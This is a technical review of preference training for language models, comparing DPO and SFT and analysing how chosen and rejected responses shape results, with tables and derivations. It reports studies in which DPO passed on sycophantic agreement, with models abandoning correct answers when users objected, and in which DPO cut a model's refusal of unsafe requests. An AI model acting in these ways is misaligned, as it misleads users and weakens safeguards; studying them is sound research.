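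For complex instructions, one can check this before any training by sampling several answers to each request and counting how many meet all the constraints. The content of the pairs also needs checking, because even a large number of pairs may not improve constraint following if few of the preferences depend on whether a constraint was met. In the UltraMix experiments, UltraFeedback's 61,000 general-purpose pairs raised the Qwen model's IFEval score from 68.06 to 75.74 but slightly lowered the Llama model's, from 72.45 to 71.59.

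## Whether the rejected or the chosen response carries the lesson

In Huang and colleagues' experiment with the two SFT-only models, 2,000 preference pairs, equal to roughly 1% of the SFT data, brought large gains on both complex and everyday instructions. They draw the general conclusion that learning from negative samples (the rejected responses) is more efficient than learning from positive samples alone.

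Both observations are broadly sound, but the conclusion also requires that the gains came from the rejected responses and that 2,000 more positive examples would have helped less.

The comparison with the SFT data establishes neither. SFT turned a pretrained model into one that could answer requests, and training on the pairs then adjusted that ability. MuSC also relied on the SFT model to generate the pairs. Dividing each stage's gain by its number of examples therefore attributes some of SFT's effect to the pairs. The relevant comparison is with the gain from 2,000 more SFT examples in a model that has already seen 200,000 or more.

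Each pair also contains a chosen response, and the loss includes an SFT term for imitating it. I-SHEEP, which uses no rejected responses, came close to MuSC's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with the UltraChat model. It gained much less than MuSC on CFBench, which is better evidence that rejected responses helped, at least with following constraints. However, the two methods also select their positive examples differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses.

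### The SFT run in the MuSC experiments

Huang and colleagues do report a run labelled "SFT", but only for the two preference-trained models.

| Model and training | ComplexBench | CFBench all met | AlpacaEval 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 61.49 | 0.24 | 21.07 | 1,702 |
| SFT | 53.93 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 1,079 |
| MuSC | 64.73 | 0.30 | 23.74 | 1,631 |
| **Qwen2-7B-Instruct** | 67.24 | 0.36 | 15.53 | 1,688 |
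| SFT | 65.89 | 0.35 | 9.52 | 979 |
| MuSC | 70.00 | 0.44 | 20.29 | 1,613 |

MuSC raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The paper doesn't specify which answers the SFT run used, and the interpretation of this comparison depends on them. The two models started with different win rates, but after SFT both had a win rate near 10% and wrote answers of about 1,000 characters. This suggests that both imitated the same outside text, perhaps the answers that come with the WizardLM instructions, rather than their own answers, which averaged about 1,700 characters.

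If so, the run shows that imitating short answers from another source can damage a model that has already had preference training, but it doesn't show what 2,000 good positive examples would do for an SFT-only model.

### Learning from wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated positive and negative examples completely. They attached two small sets of trainable weights, or "heads", to one pretrained model. The positive head learned to imitate correct answers and the negative head learned to imitate incorrect ones, both with the ordinary SFT loss. The combined model, called Likra (for "likelihood ratio"), answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option with the highest score:

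$$s(y)=\log p_{+}(y\mid x)-\log p_{-}(y\mid x).$$

One of the Likra paper's examples asks which substance is a compound. Suppose the positive head gives "table salt" a log-probability of −2.0 and the wrong answer, "salt water", −1.8, so on its own it picks the wrong answer. If the negative head gives the two answers −2.9 and −1.5, subtracting these from the positive head's values gives scores of 0.9 and −0.3, and Likra picks table salt.

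The main test used ARC, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. The pretrained Mistral 7B model got 60% right. SFT on correct answers raised this to 66%, and Likra reached 81%. Most of Likra's improvement came between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points in only eight more updates, whereas each doubling of the positive examples added less than one point to the SFT model. A version that used the original model in place of the positive head, and so had no positive training, improved in much the same way.

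A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the pretrained model already had the knowledge and that the negative head helped it separate true answers from plausible ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a few thousand preference pairs mostly bring out existing abilities.

Part of the gain may come from removing a bias that both heads share. A model tends to give common, fluent phrases a high probability whether or not they answer the question, and subtracting one head's score from the other's removes much of this bias. Even a negative head trained on unrelated text from another test raised accuracy to about 70%, above SFT, although that text contains no information about which science answers are wrong.

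Likra's results are also hard to apply to DPO. Likra only has to choose among a few given options, and ruling out one of four raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. Ruling out one 118-word notice leaves countless other notices, good and bad. Likra also keeps its knowledge of wrong answers in a separate head, while DPO has to lower their probability in the same model that writes the response. Hamdan and Yuret note that Likra can't easily generate text, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions. Their results show that negative examples can be very informative, but not how much of that information DPO can use.

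In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues for negative examples on philosophical grounds. People's preferences depend on context and on many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify them. Errors such as a false statement or a broken format are separate and can be checked, so a list of prohibitions can gradually rule out the bad responses. Cheng presents no new experiments and accepts that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone.

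The argument fits explicit constraints better than everyday requests, but even there it doesn't quite describe a preference pair. A rejected notice isn't labelled with its error. An exclamation mark is an error only if the instruction forbids it, so the model can't learn a general rule against exclamation marks.

### What the formula for DPO implies

The case for the chosen response comes mainly from Pan and colleagues. It starts from their formula for DPO's target model, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the response's probabilities among the chosen and the rejected responses.

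The logarithm of the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ has the same form as Likra's score, and the chosen and rejected distributions affect it equally. Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the rejected distribution often matters less. Suppose a type of response makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses. Its ratio is 0.005 if it makes up 20% of the rejected responses and 0.0025 if it makes up 40%. Either ratio is close to zero when raised to the power of $1/\beta$, so the model avoids such responses in both cases.

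The argument is weaker when the two distributions overlap. If a kind of response makes up 30% of the chosen responses, reducing its share of the rejected ones from 30% to 15% doubles the ratio of chosen to rejected, and a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the change. MuSC's chosen and rejected responses come from the same model and overlap heavily, so under the formula its rejected responses have a large effect.

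Pan and colleagues also argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. In their example, where $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the best possible model writes exactly like the chosen responses.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model writes A 30% of the time, the rejected response is A 30% of the time, and the chosen response is A 40% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the best model writes A 40% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, it writes A 97% of the time, because the formula amplifies the small difference between the chosen responses and the model's own. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows why the chosen responses need not be an upper limit.

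### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their view on the SFT-only Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. They then fixed either the chosen or the rejected response and varied the other. They repeated each run three times and averaged the scores. The table gives their results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts.

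| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| DPO, best over low | 34.5 | 76.9 |
| DPO, best over medium | 34.2 | 76.7 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| DPO, medium over worst | 26.7 | 75.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 |
| More SFT, on the best responses | 35.8 | 74.1 |
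| Online DPO, best over current model's | 37.6 | 74.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. Because a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, the researchers then varied the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same. Widening the gap raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

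The results differ for constraints. On IFEval, changing either response moved the score by less than 2 points, with no clear advantage for the chosen side. More SFT on the best responses achieved 97% of best-over-worst DPO's gain in win rate, but none of its gain on IFEval. Similarly, in the comparison between I-SHEEP and MuSC, positive examples brought most of the improvement on everyday requests but much less of the improvement on constraints.

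The evidence for that pattern is still limited. DPO's advantage over SFT on IFEval is 3.3 points, or about 18 of the 541 prompts. The advantage also didn't clearly recur on the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset (4,603 prompts), where every version of DPO and SFT lowered the IFEval score by 2 to 8 points.

### When DPO reduces to SFT

The last row of the table tests another theorem, in which Pan and colleagues show that an online version of DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses. In this version, the chosen responses stay fixed, and the current model writes new rejected responses throughout training.

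The main step is a standard identity. If a model samples responses from its own distribution, the average gradient of their log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Pushing down one sampled response does change the model. But over many samples these changes cancel, because the probabilities always have to sum to one. The rejected responses still affect the factor that scales each DPO update. Replacing that factor with a straight-line approximation, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14z$, gives

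$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

When $\beta$ is small, online DPO is therefore roughly SFT with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The experimental results support this, since online DPO and further SFT scored similarly on all five benchmarks. The largest difference was 1.8 points, on AlpacaEval 2.

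The same identity has the opposite effect in MuSC, where the chosen responses are the model's own answers to the full instruction, so the push towards them averages about zero at the first update. The rejected responses answer a different instruction, so the push away from them does not average to zero and mainly determines the direction of early training.

The cancellation isn't exact, because Huang and colleagues generated the responses at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers more common than the model's probabilities imply. Imitating these responses would make the model somewhat more predictable. Later, as the model moves away from its starting point, the chosen responses and the added SFT term serve mostly to keep it close to that point, because they train it to imitate its old answers.

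This is a better argument for the importance of negative samples in MuSC than the size of the SFT dataset. But it depends on how MuSC makes its pairs. I-SHEEP also trains a model on its own answers, but first discards those with low scores. The remaining answers are better than average, so the push towards them doesn't cancel out, and positive examples alone can improve the model. When the chosen responses come from a stronger model, as many of the best responses in UltraFeedback do, they can also contain things that the model being trained would rarely write.

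### Weak responses with a useful difference

A third view is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than either response on its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from this difference even if both responses are no better than what it already writes. For the hypothesis to hold, SFT on the chosen responses should bring no gain or do harm, and preference training on the pairs should lift the model above the level of the chosen responses.

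They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. The researchers trained it on responses with known numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

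SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and went far past both, until nearly every word became a heading. The two-response example predicts this kind of extrapolation, which also shows that the chosen response doesn't limit how far DPO moves the model.

The second test concerned general quality. For 50,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, and then trained the larger model. Its average score over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training, 62.7 after SFT on its own answers, 64.3 after DPO with its own answers as the chosen ones, and 63.2 after DPO with the pairs reversed. The gain is small, but it can't have come from imitating something better, because the model had written all the chosen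 responses itself, as in MuSC.

The largest experiment started from the same Tulu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. Tulu 3's developers had built its preference data from about 271,000 prompts, with responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and ratings from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one in the same family. They assumed the larger model's response was better, so nobody rated the responses. The next table compares each trained model with the model that wrote its chosen responses. The last two columns are averages over 11 benchmarks.

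| Preference data | Chosen model, IFEval | Trained model, IFEval | Chosen model, AlpacaEval 2 | Trained model, AlpacaEval 2 | Chosen model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.3 | – | 12.2 | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 44.2 | 72.5 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 76.5 | 75.0 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 64.0 | 78.6 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
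| Original Tulu 3 data | – | 80.4 | – | 32.8 | – | 63.0 |

The pairs from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the original data on average. On IFEval, which is especially relevant to constraints, this Qwen model scored 7 points below the Tulu model, yet its pairs raised the Tulu model's score by 7 points. But the Qwen model was stronger in mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH compared with the Tulu model's 31.2, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from the quality of the chosen answers.

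Geng and colleagues then made pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps gave no further improvement. Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained. SFT helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses improved the model less than DPO on the best pairs from the 3-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues note that the Tulu model had already had SFT on strong responses, so more SFT may have had little to add.

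They also give a mathematical model of how this can work. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes with a straight boundary. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the boundaries of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the worse teacher's. In high dimensions and with suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

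$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\nu>0,$$

where $\nu$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student. A student with $\alpha_0=0.6$ is right about 70% of the time. Teachers with $\alpha_c=0.3$ and $\alpha_r=0.1$ are right about 60% and 53% of the time. The useful term is $0.2\times0.64=0.128$, so the student can improve as long as $\nu$ is below about 0.21. Unrelated errors in high dimensions rarely overlap that much. The teachers' errors can still do harm if they are systematic and happen to reinforce the student's own.

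### Later tests of the hypothesis

The method was soon used to train a major open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that simply using better models to write responses didn't improve on the older preference data, but widening the difference between the two responses did. The final data combined pairs from two models of different sizes with pairs judged by a GPT model, and the report found that the two kinds brought complementary gains. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), each kind supplied 125,000 pairs, and the first kind used Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Olmo 3 therefore supports the use of large differences, but it doesn't test weak chosen responses, since a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses for a 7-billion-parameter model.

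Blank and colleagues offer one of the cleanest comparisons of SFT and DPO because both runs used the same chosen responses. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate was about 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs gave 0.6%.

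Almost none of the training examples involved a user correcting the model. Qwen3-32B gives way to user corrections far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO passed on this tendency through ordinary-looking responses. This is strong evidence that the difference between chosen and rejected responses can teach a behaviour, in this case an undesirable one, that the chosen responses teach only weakly.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between SFT and DPO on reasoning tasks. SFT on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model made a stronger model worse, but DPO improved it when those solutions were the chosen responses and a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions were the rejected ones. The gain was similar to that from DPO on verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

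They also made four kinds of pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect responses. All four raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the pairs with an incorrect chosen response and a correct rejected one. Gains this small can therefore come from something other than learning to prefer correct answers, and researchers without this control could easily misread them.

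Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report the most serious failure in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, for which a judge had compared responses from many models. Its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points, and its IFEval score by 7.79. When they replaced those responses with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model, the four-benchmark average fell by 0.14 points and the IFEval score by 0.31, averaged over several such pairs of models.

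They attribute the failure to style. If the larger model has some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone can identify which model wrote which response with 75% accuracy, regardless of the quality of the content. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because the differences in style remain. In practice, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Curci and colleagues also drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Three of four other models that they trained did better with these responses than with those from a single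 pair of models, but all fell well short of the results with judged data.

This failure counts against simple versions of both the chosen-response view and the difference view. Most of the models that wrote the chosen responses were far stronger than the 1-billion-parameter model being trained and clearly better than the models that wrote the rejected ones. A smaller study, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), also found a case where pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model failed to improve a stronger model, even though the larger of the two was right more often.

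MuSC uses one model to write both responses, which largely avoids differences between two writers' habits. The responses in a pair can still differ systematically in ways unrelated to compliance, for example if instructions with fewer constraints tend to produce shorter answers.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of quality. Hamdan and Yuret define it as whether the answer is correct, Pan and colleagues as a reward model's score, Geng and colleagues as either GPT-4o's rating or the benchmark average of the model that wrote the response, and Huang and colleagues as the number of constraints met.

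The two studies of the Tulu 3 model agree more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping once the gap is large enough, which could explain why Pan and colleagues saw so little change when they varied the rejected response. Both found that poor chosen responses limit the gains. Geng and colleagues' weak responses averaged 3.98 out of 5, so they may well have been better than Pan and colleagues' "low" responses, but nobody has rated the two sets on the same scale.

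The papers do conflict over whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model's responses can be, but the evidence is against a strict limit. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet the Tulu model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on chosen responses from a model that scored 17.8. Length or style may explain part of that gain, but it is harder for them to explain the rise on IFEval, which uses code to check whether responses meet the constraints.

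For SFT-only models and constraints, a fairly small experiment could settle most of what remains. It would start from the UltraChat model and use MuSC's 2,000 instructions, without the token weights or the added SFT term. Four runs would use the same answers to the full instructions, as the chosen responses in the first three and as the rejected ones in the fourth:

- SFT on the chosen responses alone.
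- DPO with MuSC's rejected responses.
- DPO with a second answer to the full instruction as the rejected response, so that the two responses have no systematic difference.
- DPO with MuSC's pairs reversed.

A fifth run would keep MuSC's rejected responses and take the chosen ones from a stronger model. Each run would need a separately chosen learning rate and several repeats, and the tests should include IFEval or IFBench as well as AlpacaEval 2.

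The gradient argument suggests that the rejected responses supply the direction. If so, the first and third runs should change little, the second should improve compliance, and the fourth should reduce it. A large gain from the first run would refute this. If the fifth run raised the win rate much more than the constraint scores, that result would support the idea that good chosen responses mainly improve everyday answers.

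To test the claim about efficiency, the experimenters would also have to repeat the runs with, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 instructions, since the claim is about how fast scores rise with each added example. They would have to give SFT twice as many examples as DPO has pairs, because each pair contains two responses.

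## Which rejected responses help, and how they can do harm

If rejected responses set the direction of training, as they probably do in MuSC, the choice of which ones to train on matters. Some researchers favour near misses, which differ only a little from a good answer, while others favour responses much worse than the chosen one. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "near".

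### Three kinds of closeness

Suppose the chosen notice correctly says the water will be off on Tuesday. A separately written notice that gives the wrong day is plausible but wrong. The chosen notice with an exclamation mark added is similar in wording. A notice that follows every instruction but opens with the apology is nearly equal in reward, meaning a reward model would score it about the same as the chosen notice.

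Two responses can be similar in wording without being similar in quality, and vice versa. Changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in a notice alters one word but makes the notice useless, while two good notices may have hardly a sentence in common.

Most of the evidence for near misses comes from plausible mistakes. Likra, for example, gained more from wrong answers to science questions than from unrelated text. Support for wide gaps comes mostly from work on differences in reward, such as the margin-based selection methods of Deng and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues. A rejected response can be both plausible and widely separated from the chosen one if it is a believable mistake with a much lower reward.

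Labels are less reliable when the gap in reward is small, but some near misses can still be labelled reliably. A reward model for general quality might score the notice with the exclamation mark almost the same as the one without it, but the instruction forbids exclamation marks, so the label rejecting that notice is certainly right.

### How low the reward should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested gaps of many sizes. They had a model answer each prompt 200 times and scored the answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$.

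Seven answers give 21 pairs, so the researchers trained 21 versions of each of four models with DPO. Two of the four, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, were SFT-only models trained on UltraChat. The best results usually came from choosing the answer near $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejecting the one near $\mu-2\sigma$.

The most detailed scores are for the preference-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 answers per prompt. The table gives its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 23.75 before training.

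| Rejected answer | Highest answer chosen | Answer near μ+2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Near μ+2σ | 28.42 | – |
| Near μ+σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Near μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Near μ−σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Near μ−2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |

When the highest-rated answer was the chosen one, rejecting an average answer did almost as well as rejecting one near $\mu-2\sigma$, and the difference is well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Scores clearly fell only when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers was very small, or when the rejected answer was the lowest-rated one.

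Xiao and colleagues attribute the second loss to overfitting on outliers. In their experiments, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. They also argue that a very large reward difference leaves DPO little to learn. This argument is weaker because they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss in place of the implicit reward. The worst of 400 answers may also often be broken in an unusual way, such as being cut off, so that the model learns little from it about ordinary mistakes.

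The finding changes how to choose preference pairs. The usual practice of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of all the samples brought no steady improvement as the number of samples grew. The researchers instead reject the lowest-scoring of five answers and choose the highest-scoring of as many as their compute allows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but that is still on the plateau. With 400 samples, the model scored 49.1 under this rule and 42.0 under the usual practice.

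Extra samples are therefore most useful for finding a better chosen response. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the chosen response mattered much more than changing the rejected one.

The SFT-only models gained from very few samples. Pairing the better and worse of two answers raised Mistral's win rate from 6.90 to 15.12, and using the best and worst of five raised it only slightly more, to 16.03. Llama benefited more from the extra samples. Its win rate rose from 7.50 to 10.69 with two answers and to 16.58 with five.

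### Rejecting the model's own answers without a reward model

Self-Contrast, an earlier method from *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024), needs neither a reward model nor labelled preferences. It uses the example answer from the SFT data as the chosen response and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Some of the model's answers may be as good as the example, so the method tries to filter these out.

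The model writes 32 answers to each prompt. An embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors, is used to compare each answer with the SFT example. On the two general datasets, UltraChat and Nectar, the researchers kept the least similar quarter of the answers and drew rejected responses from it at random. On HH, the dialogue dataset, they kept three quarters.

Tests of the method used SFT-only versions of Mistral 7B, with 16,000 to 18,000 prompts per dataset. The HH column gives the percentage of answers that a reward model preferred to the dataset's own.

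| Training | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Nectar, MT-Bench | HH, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02 |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74 |
| One unfiltered answer rejected | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.53 |
| One filtered answer rejected | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.26 |
| Eight filtered answers rejected | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.72 |
| Sixteen filtered answers rejected | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.45 |

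Most of the gain came from the first rejected answer. On UltraChat, it raised the score on an 80-question test by 0.85, and fifteen more added only 0.12. Using sixteen rejected answers per prompt means training on sixteen times as many pairs, so some of that 0.12 may come from longer training.

The theory behind using several rejected answers assumes that good answers are alike while bad ones vary. Most of the random variation in the gradient then comes from the rejected side, and averaging over several rejected answers reduces it. Suppose the rejected side has nine times the variance of the chosen side and the two are independent. One chosen answer with 16 rejected ones then gives as precise a gradient as 6.4 ordinary pairs, and adding more rejected answers can never raise this above 10 pairs. The calculation covers only random variation, so it doesn't show that extra rejected answers can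 replace new prompts.

The main evidence that near misses help comes from the method's filter, which keeps the answers least similar to the example. As Liu, Song and colleagues kept a smaller share, more of the rejected answers were worse than the example, according to a reward model. But the trained model did worse once the share became too small, and the most distant answers were more likely to be off topic or too easy to tell apart from the example. This is compatible with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, which favours wide reward gaps but also found that the most extreme rejected answers worked badly.

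### How both responses can become less likely

A well-chosen rejected response can still do harm, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, which leaves 50% for everything else. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. With $\beta=0.1$, two very different outcomes have the same loss:

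| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Good outcome | 60% | 3% | 37% | 0.616 |
| Bad outcome | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.616 |

In both outcomes, the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. In the bad outcome, however, the chosen response has lost half its probability to responses outside the pair.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the loss falls while the chosen responses become less likely. The effect is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to push the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

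Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases of the chosen one. Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction following, where DPO usually improves results. None of the 84 models in *Finding the Sweet Spot* scored below its starting point, which supports that view. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning.

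A loss that depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses can also leave some qualities untrained. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), DPO after SFT cut a model's refusal rate on harmless Hausa prompts from 40.5% to 11.0%, but it did not reward fluent Hausa.

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely but doesn't require it. If a model could adjust the score of each response separately, a DPO step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response would always become more likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw this happen after one training step on a single pair, but after one step on a whole set of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute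 part of this drop to related responses, since an update for one also changes the others.

### Why similar responses fall together

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. They used SFT to train models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

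The explanation lies in how a model scores words. It summarises the preceding text as a vector, and scores each possible next token $z$ by multiplying that vector with the token's own vector, $u_z$. DPO moves the summary in the direction $u_{y_w}-u_{y_l}$, which changes the score of every token in proportion to

$$u_z\cdot(u_{y_w}-u_{y_l}).$$

Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which points towards agreement. The scores therefore change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" falls less than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which partly offsets the fall for "No".

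For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's summary vectors across the tokens of the chosen response, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES}=a\cdot b-\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. In tests of DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which measures how much of one text has to change to produce the other, did not predict the fall, so similarity inside the model matters more than similar wording.

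In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. If all the summary vectors pointed in roughly the same direction, a rejected response 1.6 times as long as the chosen one would have $b\approx1.6a$ and a positive score of $0.6\lVert a\rVert^2$. The 74-word and 118-word water notices have about that length ratio, so MuSC may produce risky pairs when it drops a word limit.

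The most serious failure came from pairs whose two responses were too similar. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The training instead lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some of MuSC's pairs have a similar weakness, because both responses may meet the dropped constraint or both may break it.

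### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied displacement at a scale closer to MuSC's, with 5,000 pairs and SFT-trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text all fell, while the probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose. Summed over a response, the log-probability of these tokens went from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

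The squeezing effect follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. When a training step of size $\eta$ pushes down an answer $l$, the score of $l$ falls by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and the score of every other answer $i$ rises by $\eta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$. The most likely of these other answers therefore gets the largest increase.

For example, suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%. Pushing down the last one with $\eta=2$ changes them to 76.9%, 15.9%, 7.2% and 0.05%. The most likely answer gains about 17 percentage points, of which only about one comes from the rejected answer. The rest come from the two answers that nobody rejected.

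In DPO, the push towards the chosen response cancels this side effect wherever both responses have the same preceding text. Once the texts diverge, nothing cancels it directly. The model's most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them makes repeated phrases more common.

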